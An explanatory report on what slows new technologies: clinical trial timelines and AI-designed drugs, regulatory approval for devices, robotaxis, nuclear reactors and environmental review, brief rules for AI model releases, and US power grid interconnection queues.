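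If a drug goes through three trials in a row and each takes 15.9 months to enrol, enrolment accounts for about 48 of the 112 months. Gaps account for another 17. That leaves 47 months for setting up the trials, treating and following the last patients, analysing the results and getting approval. The figure for enrolment is probably too high, since phase I trials need few people, but finding patients clearly takes a large part of the time. It has not been getting faster, either. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that average enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. (IQVIA seems to have revised its 2024 figure.)

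The gaps between trials are the easiest part to shorten in principle, because no patient is taking the drug while the sponsor analyses results, raises money and plans the next phase. The gaps reached 32 months in 2022, after the pandemic disrupted research, and fell to 17 months by 2024. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by 3 months in 2025.

Official review takes up a small part of the total time. The 16-month average in the table includes the time sponsors spend answering the FDA's questions. For cancer drugs, *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found a median review time of 6 months. But regulators also decide what evidence a sponsor must collect, and those requirements can add years to a trial even when the review is short.

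### Waiting for bones to break

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause, shows how long the biological wait can be even when scientists have good drugs to test. Female rats lose bone in much the same way after their ovaries are removed, so researchers can predict fairly well which drugs will help people. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives a phase III success rate of 83.7% for osteoporosis drugs, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

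To show that a drug prevents fractures, a phase III trial has to be large and long, because fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk. A trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

A sponsor can shorten a trial by enrolling more people, but only up to a point. A trial that follows 12,000 people for four years provides 48,000 person-years of data. A trial with 48,000 people could provide as much in one year, but the sponsor would have to recruit four times as many participants. A drug meant to strengthen bone might also need more than a year to work, and a one-year trial would not show whether the benefit lasted or whether harms appeared later.

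Another option is a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about, because it can be measured sooner. Bone density is an obvious candidate for osteoporosis. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to accept it, and blames the delay on scattered trial data, an unclear approval process and a lack of funding. Few companies want to pay to validate a marker that all their competitors can then use.

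Some caution about using bone density as a surrogate was reasonable, though. In a trial that Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in patients' lower spines by about 35% over four years. It did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and patients who took it had more fractures elsewhere. Surrogates can shorten trials by years, but researchers need long trials that measure outcomes such as fractures to learn when a surrogate is reliable.

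### Why some drugs were much faster

The lung cancer drug sotorasib reached the American market in 2021, about 2.8 years after its first human trial. According to Smith and colleagues, the fastest tenth of cancer drugs took 4.9 years or less. Sotorasib acts on a mutant protein that scientists already knew well, and its developer, Amgen, tested it only in patients with that mutation. Once the drug showed signs of working, the phase I trial expanded directly into phase II.

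Amgen also used a surrogate endpoint. Tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, and the FDA approved the drug on that evidence before Amgen could show that patients lived longer. This route, called accelerated approval, requires the company to run further trials while the drug is on sale.

Choosing patients by their biology seems to save time more generally. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed this way spent a median of 59 months in clinical development, compared with 94 for others. Regulatory review took about 6 months for both, so all the time was saved before the application. But sponsors can shorten development mainly when a drug has a large, early effect, so a company that copied Amgen's trial design with a weaker drug would probably not get the same result.

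Covid-19 vaccines were faster still, taking an average of seven months from the first trial to emergency authorisation, according to an earlier IQVIA report, *Global Trends in R&D* (2021). The report gives a median of 9 years and 4 months for vaccines approved in the previous five years. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could prepare factories during the trials. Companies also overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

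Covid-19 vaccine trials were short because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people within months, and their trial soon had the 170 cases it used for its main result. An osteoporosis trial with as much money and as many volunteers would still have had to wait for enough fractures to occur. Emergency authorisation also required less follow-up than full approval, which the Pfizer vaccine received in the United States about 16 months after its first human trial began.

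### What would faster laboratories change?

Sertkaya and Berger cite an earlier study in which preclinical work took 31 months on average and the clinical stage 95, apparently including review. The total is 126 months, or ten and a half years. If AI made preclinical work ten times faster, it would take about 3 months, and the total would fall to

31/10 + 95 ≈ 98 months

This makes the whole process only about 1.3 times faster, as the formula for speeding up part of a process predicts. Doubling the speed of the clinical stage alone would save more time, cutting the total to about 79 months.

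In a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen, 80 people in the drug industry reported that AI was cutting the time and cost of preclinical work by up to 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*. A 70% cut in time would save about 22 of the 126 months, but 70% is the top of the reported range, and the respondents have a stake in the technology. By mid-2026, no drug discovered by AI had won FDA approval.

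Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is one of the most advanced drugs designed with AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate after about 18 months. Volunteers first took it in late 2021. The first patient in a phase III trial received it in September 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Approval would then come eight or nine years after the first human trial, close to the usual time.

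AI can also help with the trials themselves. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* reports that the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated an AI agent could save about 10 weeks in developing a cancer drug, or about 2% of a 95-month clinical stage. The researchers modelled the effect of a product from one vendor, Medable, on a single drug programme, so the result is weak evidence about other tools. People would also have to check the agent's work, which could use up some of the time saved.

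### What would better drugs change?

So far, AI may have improved drugs' success rates more than it has sped up their development. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in phase I over the latest three years, well above that of other drugs from similar companies. In phase II they did no better than the others, and too few had finished phase III for a comparison.

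Most of these companies used AI to design molecules for already known targets. This could explain the pattern, since a better molecule may be safer but will still fail in phase II if its target has little to do with the disease. But the sample is small. If phase I success rose from 60% to 75% and nothing else changed, a drug's overall chance of approval would rise only from 12.5% to about 15.6%.

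If the success rate in human trials rose from 12.5% to 50%, developers would need two candidates for each approved drug instead of eight. The same patients and money would then produce four times as many medicines.

The wait for a treatment could also shrink even if no trial became faster. If developers try candidates one at a time and each has a chance p of success, the expected number of failures before the first success is

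(1 − p) / p

At a 12.5% success rate, developers can expect an average of seven failed candidates for each drug that works, compared with one at a 50% success rate. If each failure takes three years and candidates are tested one at a time, the higher rate saves 18 years. The actual saving would be smaller because companies often test several candidates at once. The drug that works still has to go through its own trials.

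### Could trials take one year?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even when a sponsor is confident that a drug will work, hospitals have to recruit patients and wait for them to respond to treatment.

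Teslo's distinction is right, but the two are connected. A drug with a larger effect needs a smaller trial. For a standard comparison of two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

16 × (σ / δ)²

where δ is the average improvement due to the drug and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. If the improvement is a quarter of σ, each group needs 256 patients. If it is half of σ, 64 are enough. A sponsor that recruits 20 patients a month would fill the first trial in about 26 months and the second in just over 6.

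A more effective drug does not shorten each patient's follow-up unless it also works sooner. It also does not reduce the number of patients needed to rule out rare side effects. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 64 patients on the drug, that is almost 5%. To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, a sponsor needs about 3,000 patients.

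Teslo also doubts that AI can become good enough at predicting results without faster trials. Researchers train most drug-development models on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. To improve the models, researchers need human data from trials. This is a good reason to expect gradual progress, though small early trials could supply much of the data long before large ones finish.

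Amodei's one-year figure is plausible for a single trial of a drug with a large, quick effect, such as sotorasib, whose decisive results took about 1.2 years. The figure is much less plausible for all three phases together, or for trials in osteoporosis and ageing, where the outcomes that matter take years to appear. A one-year trial in these conditions would need a surrogate endpoint that regulators had good reason to trust.

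### Starting human trials sooner

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms that focuses first on early trials. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) reports that sponsors take an average of 380 days from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to submitting their investigational new drug (IND) application. The FDA's formal review then takes 30 days, a small part of the total delay. After that, ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols.

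Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which does not repeat the scientific review. Trials there can begin within 70 days after the sponsor submits a final plan. Companies told Teslo informally that this was about twice as fast as in the United States. China asks applicants to commit to starting trials within 12 weeks of applying.

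FDA official Karim Mikhail writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that phase I trials may take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. This comparison probably overstates the typical gap, because the American figure is an upper limit. HHS also warns that some of China's faster routes have weaker oversight and quality control.

Part of the American plan is to tell sponsors what they need to submit. Many sponsors run months of extra manufacturing and animal studies because they fear that the FDA will stop their trial. HHS estimates that submitting only what phase I requires could save 6 to 12 months.

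The FDA is also testing a new process, the Expedited IND Pilot. Nguyen explains in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that sponsors will work with outside experts, such as academic medical centres, and send the FDA each part of the application as they finish it. Ethics boards will review the trial at the same time as the FDA, whereas most now wait until the FDA has finished. The FDA aims to choose the participants by 18 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

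Saving a full year would shorten the 126-month path by about 10%. The indirect benefit might be larger, because cheaper and quicker early trials would let companies test more ideas on people. But the saving would do little for phase III. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which uses AI to plan trials, also argues in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) that faster review does not help if a trial is poorly designed. HHS cites a finding that sponsors could have at least partly avoided 45% of their changes to trial plans.

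### Is the testing worth the wait?

The best-known case for caution is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, which spared the United States most of the harm.

Late trials also stop many drugs that had seemed promising. By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, about 58 of every 100 drugs that enter phase III win approval. If regulators let companies sell all 100 after phase II, patients would get those 58 about three years sooner, but they would also get the 42 that would otherwise not have reached them. Some of the 42 might be useful drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons, but many would be ineffective or harmful.

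Ignoring its direct cost, a further trial is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it delays:

(1 − p) × H > p × B × t

Here p is the chance that the drug is good, H is the total harm from selling a bad one, B is the yearly benefit of a good one and t is the length of the trial in years. If B is 100 and the trial takes three years, the trial is worthwhile when H is more than about 414 with p at 58%, or more than 2,700 with p at 90%. Better drug design would raise p and so weaken the case for long trials, which gives Amodei's argument some support. The case is also weaker for deadly diseases without a good treatment, because a working drug brings a large benefit each year.

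*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates how many life-years were potentially lost worldwide before a selection of cancer drugs was approved. The median time from discovery or patent application to approval was 12 years, and the median loss over that time was about a million life-years per drug. For the lung cancer drug erlotinib, the estimate is almost two million life-years over 8.5 years, or about 230,000 for each year of delay. These are upper limits, because they assume that every suitable patient in the world would have received the drug. They also cover only drugs that turned out to work, and doctors could not have known at the start which ones would.

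Long trials also discourage companies from developing some drugs at all. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human testing begins, so each extra year of trials leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Patent extensions can restore some of that time.

Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this effect in cancer research in 2015. As Teslo summarises their results, the FDA relied on surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how easily doctors can take samples, so trial length may not explain the whole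 gap. But trial length could also explain why companies stopped developing the osteoporosis drugs.

Regulators can reduce both kinds of harm by approving a drug provisionally, for a limited group of patients, while its sponsor collects more evidence. This gets the drug to some patients years earlier, but it can make the remaining trials harder to finish, because fewer patients will accept a chance of getting a placebo once doctors can prescribe the drug.

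## How much delay do permits and safety approvals add outside medicine?

Outside medicine, official review usually takes months or a few years, and it is often not the longest step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished two reactor project reviews in 2026, one after 14 months and the other after about 18. The last two large reactors that American builders finished took about ten years to build.

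Rules can delay a product or project in three ways. The applicant must first gather evidence, such as crash data or wildlife surveys, and officials then need time to review the application. Uncertainty about what evidence officials will want can add further delay, because the applicant may collect the wrong kind, collect too much or put off the project. Published review times usually leave out the time before the application is submitted.

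### The cost of going first

Uncertainty about requirements can add months to the approval of medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in American approval than later devices did. This implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early entrants.

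Stern found that a technology's novelty made little difference to the delay, which suggests that the delay doesn't come mainly from reviewers needing longer to understand it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, the FDA put some modified versions in a new product category. These also waited longer, although reviewers had by then worked with defibrillators for years.

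Telling companies what to submit did help. After the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later products fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Some of that fall may reflect the FDA's experience, since an agency is more likely to write guidance after it has handled a few applications.

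Stern estimated that the extra wait costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops which found that companies suspended further investment when decisions took more than six years.

Lighter rules seem to have worked well for devices that regulators already understood. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared established device types that the FDA deregulated with others that it did not. Deregulation brought more and better new devices, more competitors and lower prices. A summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that deregulation can make products safer, perhaps because companies become easier to sue. These results provide little evidence about devices that nobody has used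 before.

### Self-driving cars

An American self-driving taxi company needs several permissions. Federal rules cover how its cars are built, while each state decides whether they can drive themselves on its roads. Some states and cities also regulate taxi services. In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run self-driving cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to offer rides in them. Waymo asked the commission in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and got it eight months later.

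Waymo has largely avoided federal delays by using cars that still have steering wheels and pedals. Amazon's Zoox needed an exemption from federal standards because its car has neither. Zoox got the first such exemption for commercial use in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). In September, Techdirt reported that the federal road safety agency was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process. The government has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*) and is working on new requirements for how such cars behave in traffic (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)).

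By October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*) and had about 4,000 cars (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Politics is the main obstacle to Waymo in New York City. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, describes how the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions kept the company out while it was carrying passengers in ten other American cities.

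In other fields, rules explain much less of the delay. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the general public could first ride without a human driver in 2020, near Phoenix. Arizona had hardly any restrictions, so most of those eleven years went into making the technology work.

Permits no longer appear to be the main limit on Waymo's fleets, since the largest are not in the most lenient states. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that at least 2,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,600 cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, under some of the strictest rules in the country. Phoenix, Austin, Dallas and Houston, where rules are more lenient, had about 950 between them. This is only a rough test because demand for taxis also differs between cities, but Waymo could evidently have put more cars in Texas and Arizona if it had wanted to.

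Even with every permit, Waymo will need time to build its fleet. It wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). That means doubling the fleet about every six months. If Waymo could keep up that pace, it would have a million cars around the end of 2030, still less than 1% of the vehicles in the United States.

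Regulatory delays are sometimes hard to separate from technical ones. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo had already halted freeway rides for more than two months that summer. The ban is formally a regulatory delay, but the cars could not yet deal reliably with roadworks.

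Rules may matter more for driverless trucks than for driverless taxis, because a taxi company can start in one city that allows them, but a truck can cross the country without a driver only if every state on its route permits it. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and lawsuits as states decide what to allow.

### Nuclear reactors

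The Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build and run two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia and received its licences in February 2012. Builders poured the first reactor's foundation in March 2013. The two reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late.

Licensing took four of those sixteen years. Safety rules also slowed construction, because builders had to document their work in detail and get approval for some design changes. Other delays had little to do with regulators. The design was unfinished when work began, suppliers had little recent experience, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of American containment buildings had more than doubled since 1976, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise.

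In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up its work. President Trump ordered the agency in May 2025 to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

Reactor reviews have become faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, got a construction permit for a small reactor at Clinch River in September 2026, four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved Long Mott, a four-reactor plant in Texas that would mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical works. That review took 18 months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC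 Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

The 14 months at Clinch River exclude the more than three years TVA spent getting a separate site permit, which it received in 2019. Both projects also need an operating licence before they can load fuel, although the NRC can review that application during construction. Dow has not yet decided to build. It said the permit was not "a final decision by Dow to proceed", according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

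If Vogtle's licensing had taken 18 months and nothing else had changed, the project would still have taken more than 13 years. Small reactors should be quicker to build, but American utilities have yet to show this. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian company, is building the same model that TVA has chosen and hopes to finish by 2030. Its construction licence took about 29 months, twice as long as TVA's, though the American reviewers could draw on the Canadian work.

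Builders in China typically take about six years to complete a large reactor. They build similar designs repeatedly with experienced crews, so another country would not match their speed by copying only China's approval process.

### Environmental review and lawsuits

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, American federal agencies have to consider the environmental effects of a project before they fund it or give it a permit. Most projects fall into categories that need no detailed study. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. If they are likely to be significant, it has to write an environmental impact statement. For an impact statement, the agency asks the public what to study, publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them in a final version before making its decision.

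The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements completed in 2010–2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. A quarter took more than six years. In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years for impact statements and one year for the shorter environmental assessments. By 2024 the median for impact statements had fallen to a little over two years.

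In 2025 the Trump administration went further and withdrew the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, so each agency follows its own procedures. The Interior Department also announced emergency procedures to complete full environmental impact statements for some energy projects in about 28 days.

These durations overstate the delay when design and financing continue during the review. They can also understate it, because a developer may spend a year or more on surveys before the review officially begins.

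Opponents can then sue the agency for overlooking something. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied NEPA cases that reached appeals courts in 2013–2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the permit and the end of the case. Agencies won about 80% of the time, so the lawsuits delayed projects much more often than they stopped them. But few projects reach an appeals court, and some developers keep building while they wait for a ruling.

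The threat of a lawsuit also gives agencies a reason to write longer statements. One for an 88-mile railway in Utah was about 3,600 pages long, and a lower court still rejected it for leaving out the effects of more oil drilling and refining. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study. The ruling should make lawsuits less effective, although a statement written in 28 days may be easier to attack than one that took years.

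For ordinary buildings, differences between countries in permit and inspection times are small in absolute terms. The World Bank's last *Doing Business* report, published in 2019, estimated that permits and inspections for a simple warehouse took 81 days in the United States and 28 in South Korea.

Germany showed in 2022 how much time a government can save on large projects in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the German parliament let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for some terminals that import liquefied natural gas. The first, at Wilhelmshaven, opened in December, about ten months after the government announced it. It was a ship moored at a jetty, which was much quicker to set up than a terminal on land. Environmental groups objected to its release of chlorine into the sea, which a full assessment would have examined beforehand.

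### Rules for AI models

Rules on AI models themselves involve much shorter waits. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 7% of the time the NRC spent on Clinch River.

The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

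Even after a model is approved for release, a company that wants to use it to drive a taxi or control a reactor still has to satisfy the regulators of taxis or reactors. The same model could therefore reach office workers within weeks but take years to reach a control room.

### When caution saves time

Approvals prevent some accidents, but it is hard to count accidents that did not happen. Those that did happen show that a serious failure can delay a technology for longer than a careful review would have done. Judged on time alone, an extra review is worthwhile if

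reduction in the chance of a serious accident × delay after an accident > length of the review

A longer safety review can reduce total delay if it prevents a later grounding. American regulators let Boeing do much of the safety certification of its 737 MAX itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Suppose another six months of review would have cut the chance of such a grounding from 40% to 5%. The review would have avoided an expected 0.35 × 20 = 7 months of grounding, so it would have been worthwhile even if no lives had been at stake.

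The delay after a nuclear accident can be much longer. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and by late 2013 none were running. Germany shut eight reactors almost immediately and its last ones in 2023. But accidents sometimes get too much of the blame. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

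Stopping a technology after an accident can also do harm. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused more deaths from cold than the accident itself caused.

In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept expanding, so the accident harmed Cruise far more than it harmed self-driving cars in general.

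If a new technology is safer than the old one, people die because of delays in approving it. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND modeled the effects of allowing self-driving cars once they were slightly safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were almost perfect. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every scenario. This is a strong argument against waiting for near perfection, but it would fail if early crashes led to a backlash that kept the cars off the road for years.

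### Competition between jurisdictions

Companies can avoid slow approvals by moving elsewhere, which pressures strict governments to relax their rules. This works best for activities that can move, such as test fleets, factories and early drug trials, and less well for local services. Waymo can expand in Texas instead of New York, but that doesn't help New Yorkers who want a ride, and the city's taxi drivers lose nothing by keeping it out.

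A strict jurisdiction can also affect what companies do elsewhere. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). After California's ban, Waymo stopped them in all five, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply. This resembles what the political scientist David Vogel in the 1990s called the California effect, in which companies often adopt a large market's strict standards everywhere because they would rather make one product than several.

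Some rules last for decades even when foreign competitors don't face them. American farmers plant genetically modified varieties on more than 90% of their corn and soybean land, while the European Union has approved almost none for cultivation since the late 1990s. European livestock farmers nevertheless import large amounts of genetically modified soy as animal feed.

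## How do power grids and other networks hold up new technologies?

A company with all its permits may still have to wait for a power line, which it usually can't build by itself. American power plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had asked for a grid connection a median of 4.8 years earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

### Why networks are slow to build

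A railway or power line earns little until it reaches the other end, so its owner has to spend most of the money before the first customer pays. It also crosses land that belongs to many people. If a line crosses 500 properties and each owner has a 99% chance of agreeing without a dispute, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Governments can usually force owners to sell, but that takes time too.

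Users and builders may also wait for each other. Suppose a power line costs $100 million a year to own, however much power it carries, and could serve ten wind farms that don't exist yet. Each farm would make $15 million a year before paying for the line. If n farms share the cost equally, each one makes, in millions of dollars,

15 − 100/n

Each farm makes $5 million if all ten sign up, but loses about $1.7 million if only six do. A developer should therefore sign up only if it expects at least six others to do the same, but the line's owner wants signed contracts before starting construction. Timing makes this harder, because a wind farm takes about two years to build and the line may take ten.

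Texas got around the problem by building the power lines before the wind farms. In 2008 its regulators chose several windy areas and ordered about 3,600 miles of lines to them. All electricity users on the state's main grid had to pay for the lines, even if the wind farms were never built. Builders finished the lines in early 2014, at a cost of about $7 billion, and the wind farms followed.

Communication networks are also hard to start because the service is worth more when more people use it, which economists call a network effect. If a telephone costs $20 a month and being able to reach each friend or business is worth 50 cents a month, nobody should want one until 40 of their contacts have one. A new network can avoid this problem by connecting to an old one.

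### Railways, roads and wires

Grubler measured takeover times for American transport networks, taking each network's maximum length as its final level. The table adds figures from his lecture *CC* (Grubler, 2009), which also covers other countries and some household goods.

| Network or device | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| Canals, US | 31 years |
| Railways, France | 47 |
| Railways, US | 55 |
| Railways, world | 60 |
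| Surfaced roads, US | 64 |
| Radios in homes, US | 25 |
| Colour televisions replacing black-and-white, US | 15 |
| Cars replacing horses, US | 12 |

Central planning does not seem to have sped up diffusion much. Transport infrastructure as a whole took 80 years to spread in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Grubler concludes that networks hold back the devices that depend on them. But these figures measure how long a country kept extending a network, and part of a network can be useful long before the rest is built. Cars replaced horses in 12 years, while surfaced roads took 64 years to spread, so most early drivers evidently managed with the roads they had. A slow network is a bigger problem for devices that don't work without a connection.

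Electricity had a takeover time of about 40 years in American homes, similar to that of electric motors in factories. Farms waited longest, because private utilities expected them to use too little power to pay for the wires. Only about 11% of farms had electricity in 1935, when the federal government began lending money to farmers' cooperatives to build lines. By the mid-1950s more than 90% had it. The technology had hardly changed, so finance was probably the main obstacle.

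Telephones took even longer to spread. About a third of American households had one in 1920, the share fell during the Depression, and it reached 90% only around 1970. In 1956, Congress expected the interstate highway system to take about 13 years to build, but it took more than 35.

Studies of energy give similar durations. Roger Fouquet found in 2010 that, across fourteen changes of fuel or technology in Britain, the diffusion phase lasted nearly 50 years on average and the whole process from invention took more than a century. Vaclav Smil calculated that coal took about 60 years, from 1840 to 1900, to rise from 5% to half of the world's energy supply. Both dealt mostly with economies that had to build the supply network during the transition. France already had a national grid and a single state-owned utility when it raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from less than a tenth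 in 1974 to about three-quarters in 1990.

Mobile phones spread fastest in places with the worst landline networks. When Nigeria's main mobile networks opened in 2001, the country had around half a million landlines for more than 120 million people. By 2010 it had nearly 90 million mobile subscriptions. A mast serves thousands of people without a wire to each home, so operators could start in one city and pay for the next masts out of revenue. The first customers could also call anyone in the world who already had a phone. Many masts ran on diesel generators because the power grid was missing or unreliable. The grid did not improve nearly as quickly as the mobile networks grew.

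### From request to operation

In the United States, a developer that wants to connect a large power plant sends a request to a utility or regional grid operator and joins the interconnection queue. Engineers study whether the plant would overload existing equipment, which upgrades would prevent that and how much the developer must pay for them. If the developer accepts the terms, it signs an interconnection agreement, then builds the plant while the utility builds the upgrades. Engineers test the connection before the plant starts selling power.

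Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveys these queues every year in *Queued Up*. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 gigawatts (GW) were waiting at the end of 2025, about one and a half times the combined capacity of the country's power plants. The median time was well over three years from request to agreement and more than five years from request to operation.

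Most of these projects will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested in 2000–2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even after an agreement, more than 40% of requests end in withdrawal. Each withdrawal can delay the remaining projects, because engineers may have to redo their studies and divide the cost of grid upgrades again. If six plants split a $60 million upgrade equally, each pays $10 million. If two withdraw, the other four pay $15 million each, and some of them may withdraw as well.

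In the previous edition, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found that the median time from request to operation rose from 22 months for plants finished in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. The time from signing a connection agreement to operation grew from 11 months for plants finished in 2007 to 35 months in 2024, though only about a quarter of operating plants had usable dates. In California, solar plants built since 2018 typically took over four years to start operating after signing, largely because of problems outside the connection process, such as finding a buyer for the power.

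Texas connects plants faster because it uses a method called connect and manage. Plants can connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, but they must produce less when the lines are full. Requests in Texas took about 23 months to reach an agreement, compared with about 35 months elsewhere for a similar type of connection. Plant owners risk losing some sales in return for starting earlier.

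It isn't clear yet whether reforms have made the process faster elsewhere. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, told grid operators to study requests in groups and demand larger deposits. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies Berkeley Lab's data, reports that the median wait for newly finished plants fell from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 in the first half of 2026. Developers who withdrew also did so sooner, after 21 months instead of 35. But *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reports that the trade group Advanced Energy United saw no evidence by June that operators were processing requests faster. Both could be right, because the median covers only plants that finished in those six months and would fall if more of them were in Texas.

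Studies take up less than half of the total wait for an agreement. PJM operates the grid in an area stretching from New Jersey to Chicago, and its *Interconnection study statistics* (2026) covers the first group of projects to go through its new procedures. The three rounds of studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months in total. The whole cycle took about 23 months, not counting the time the projects had already spent in the queue.

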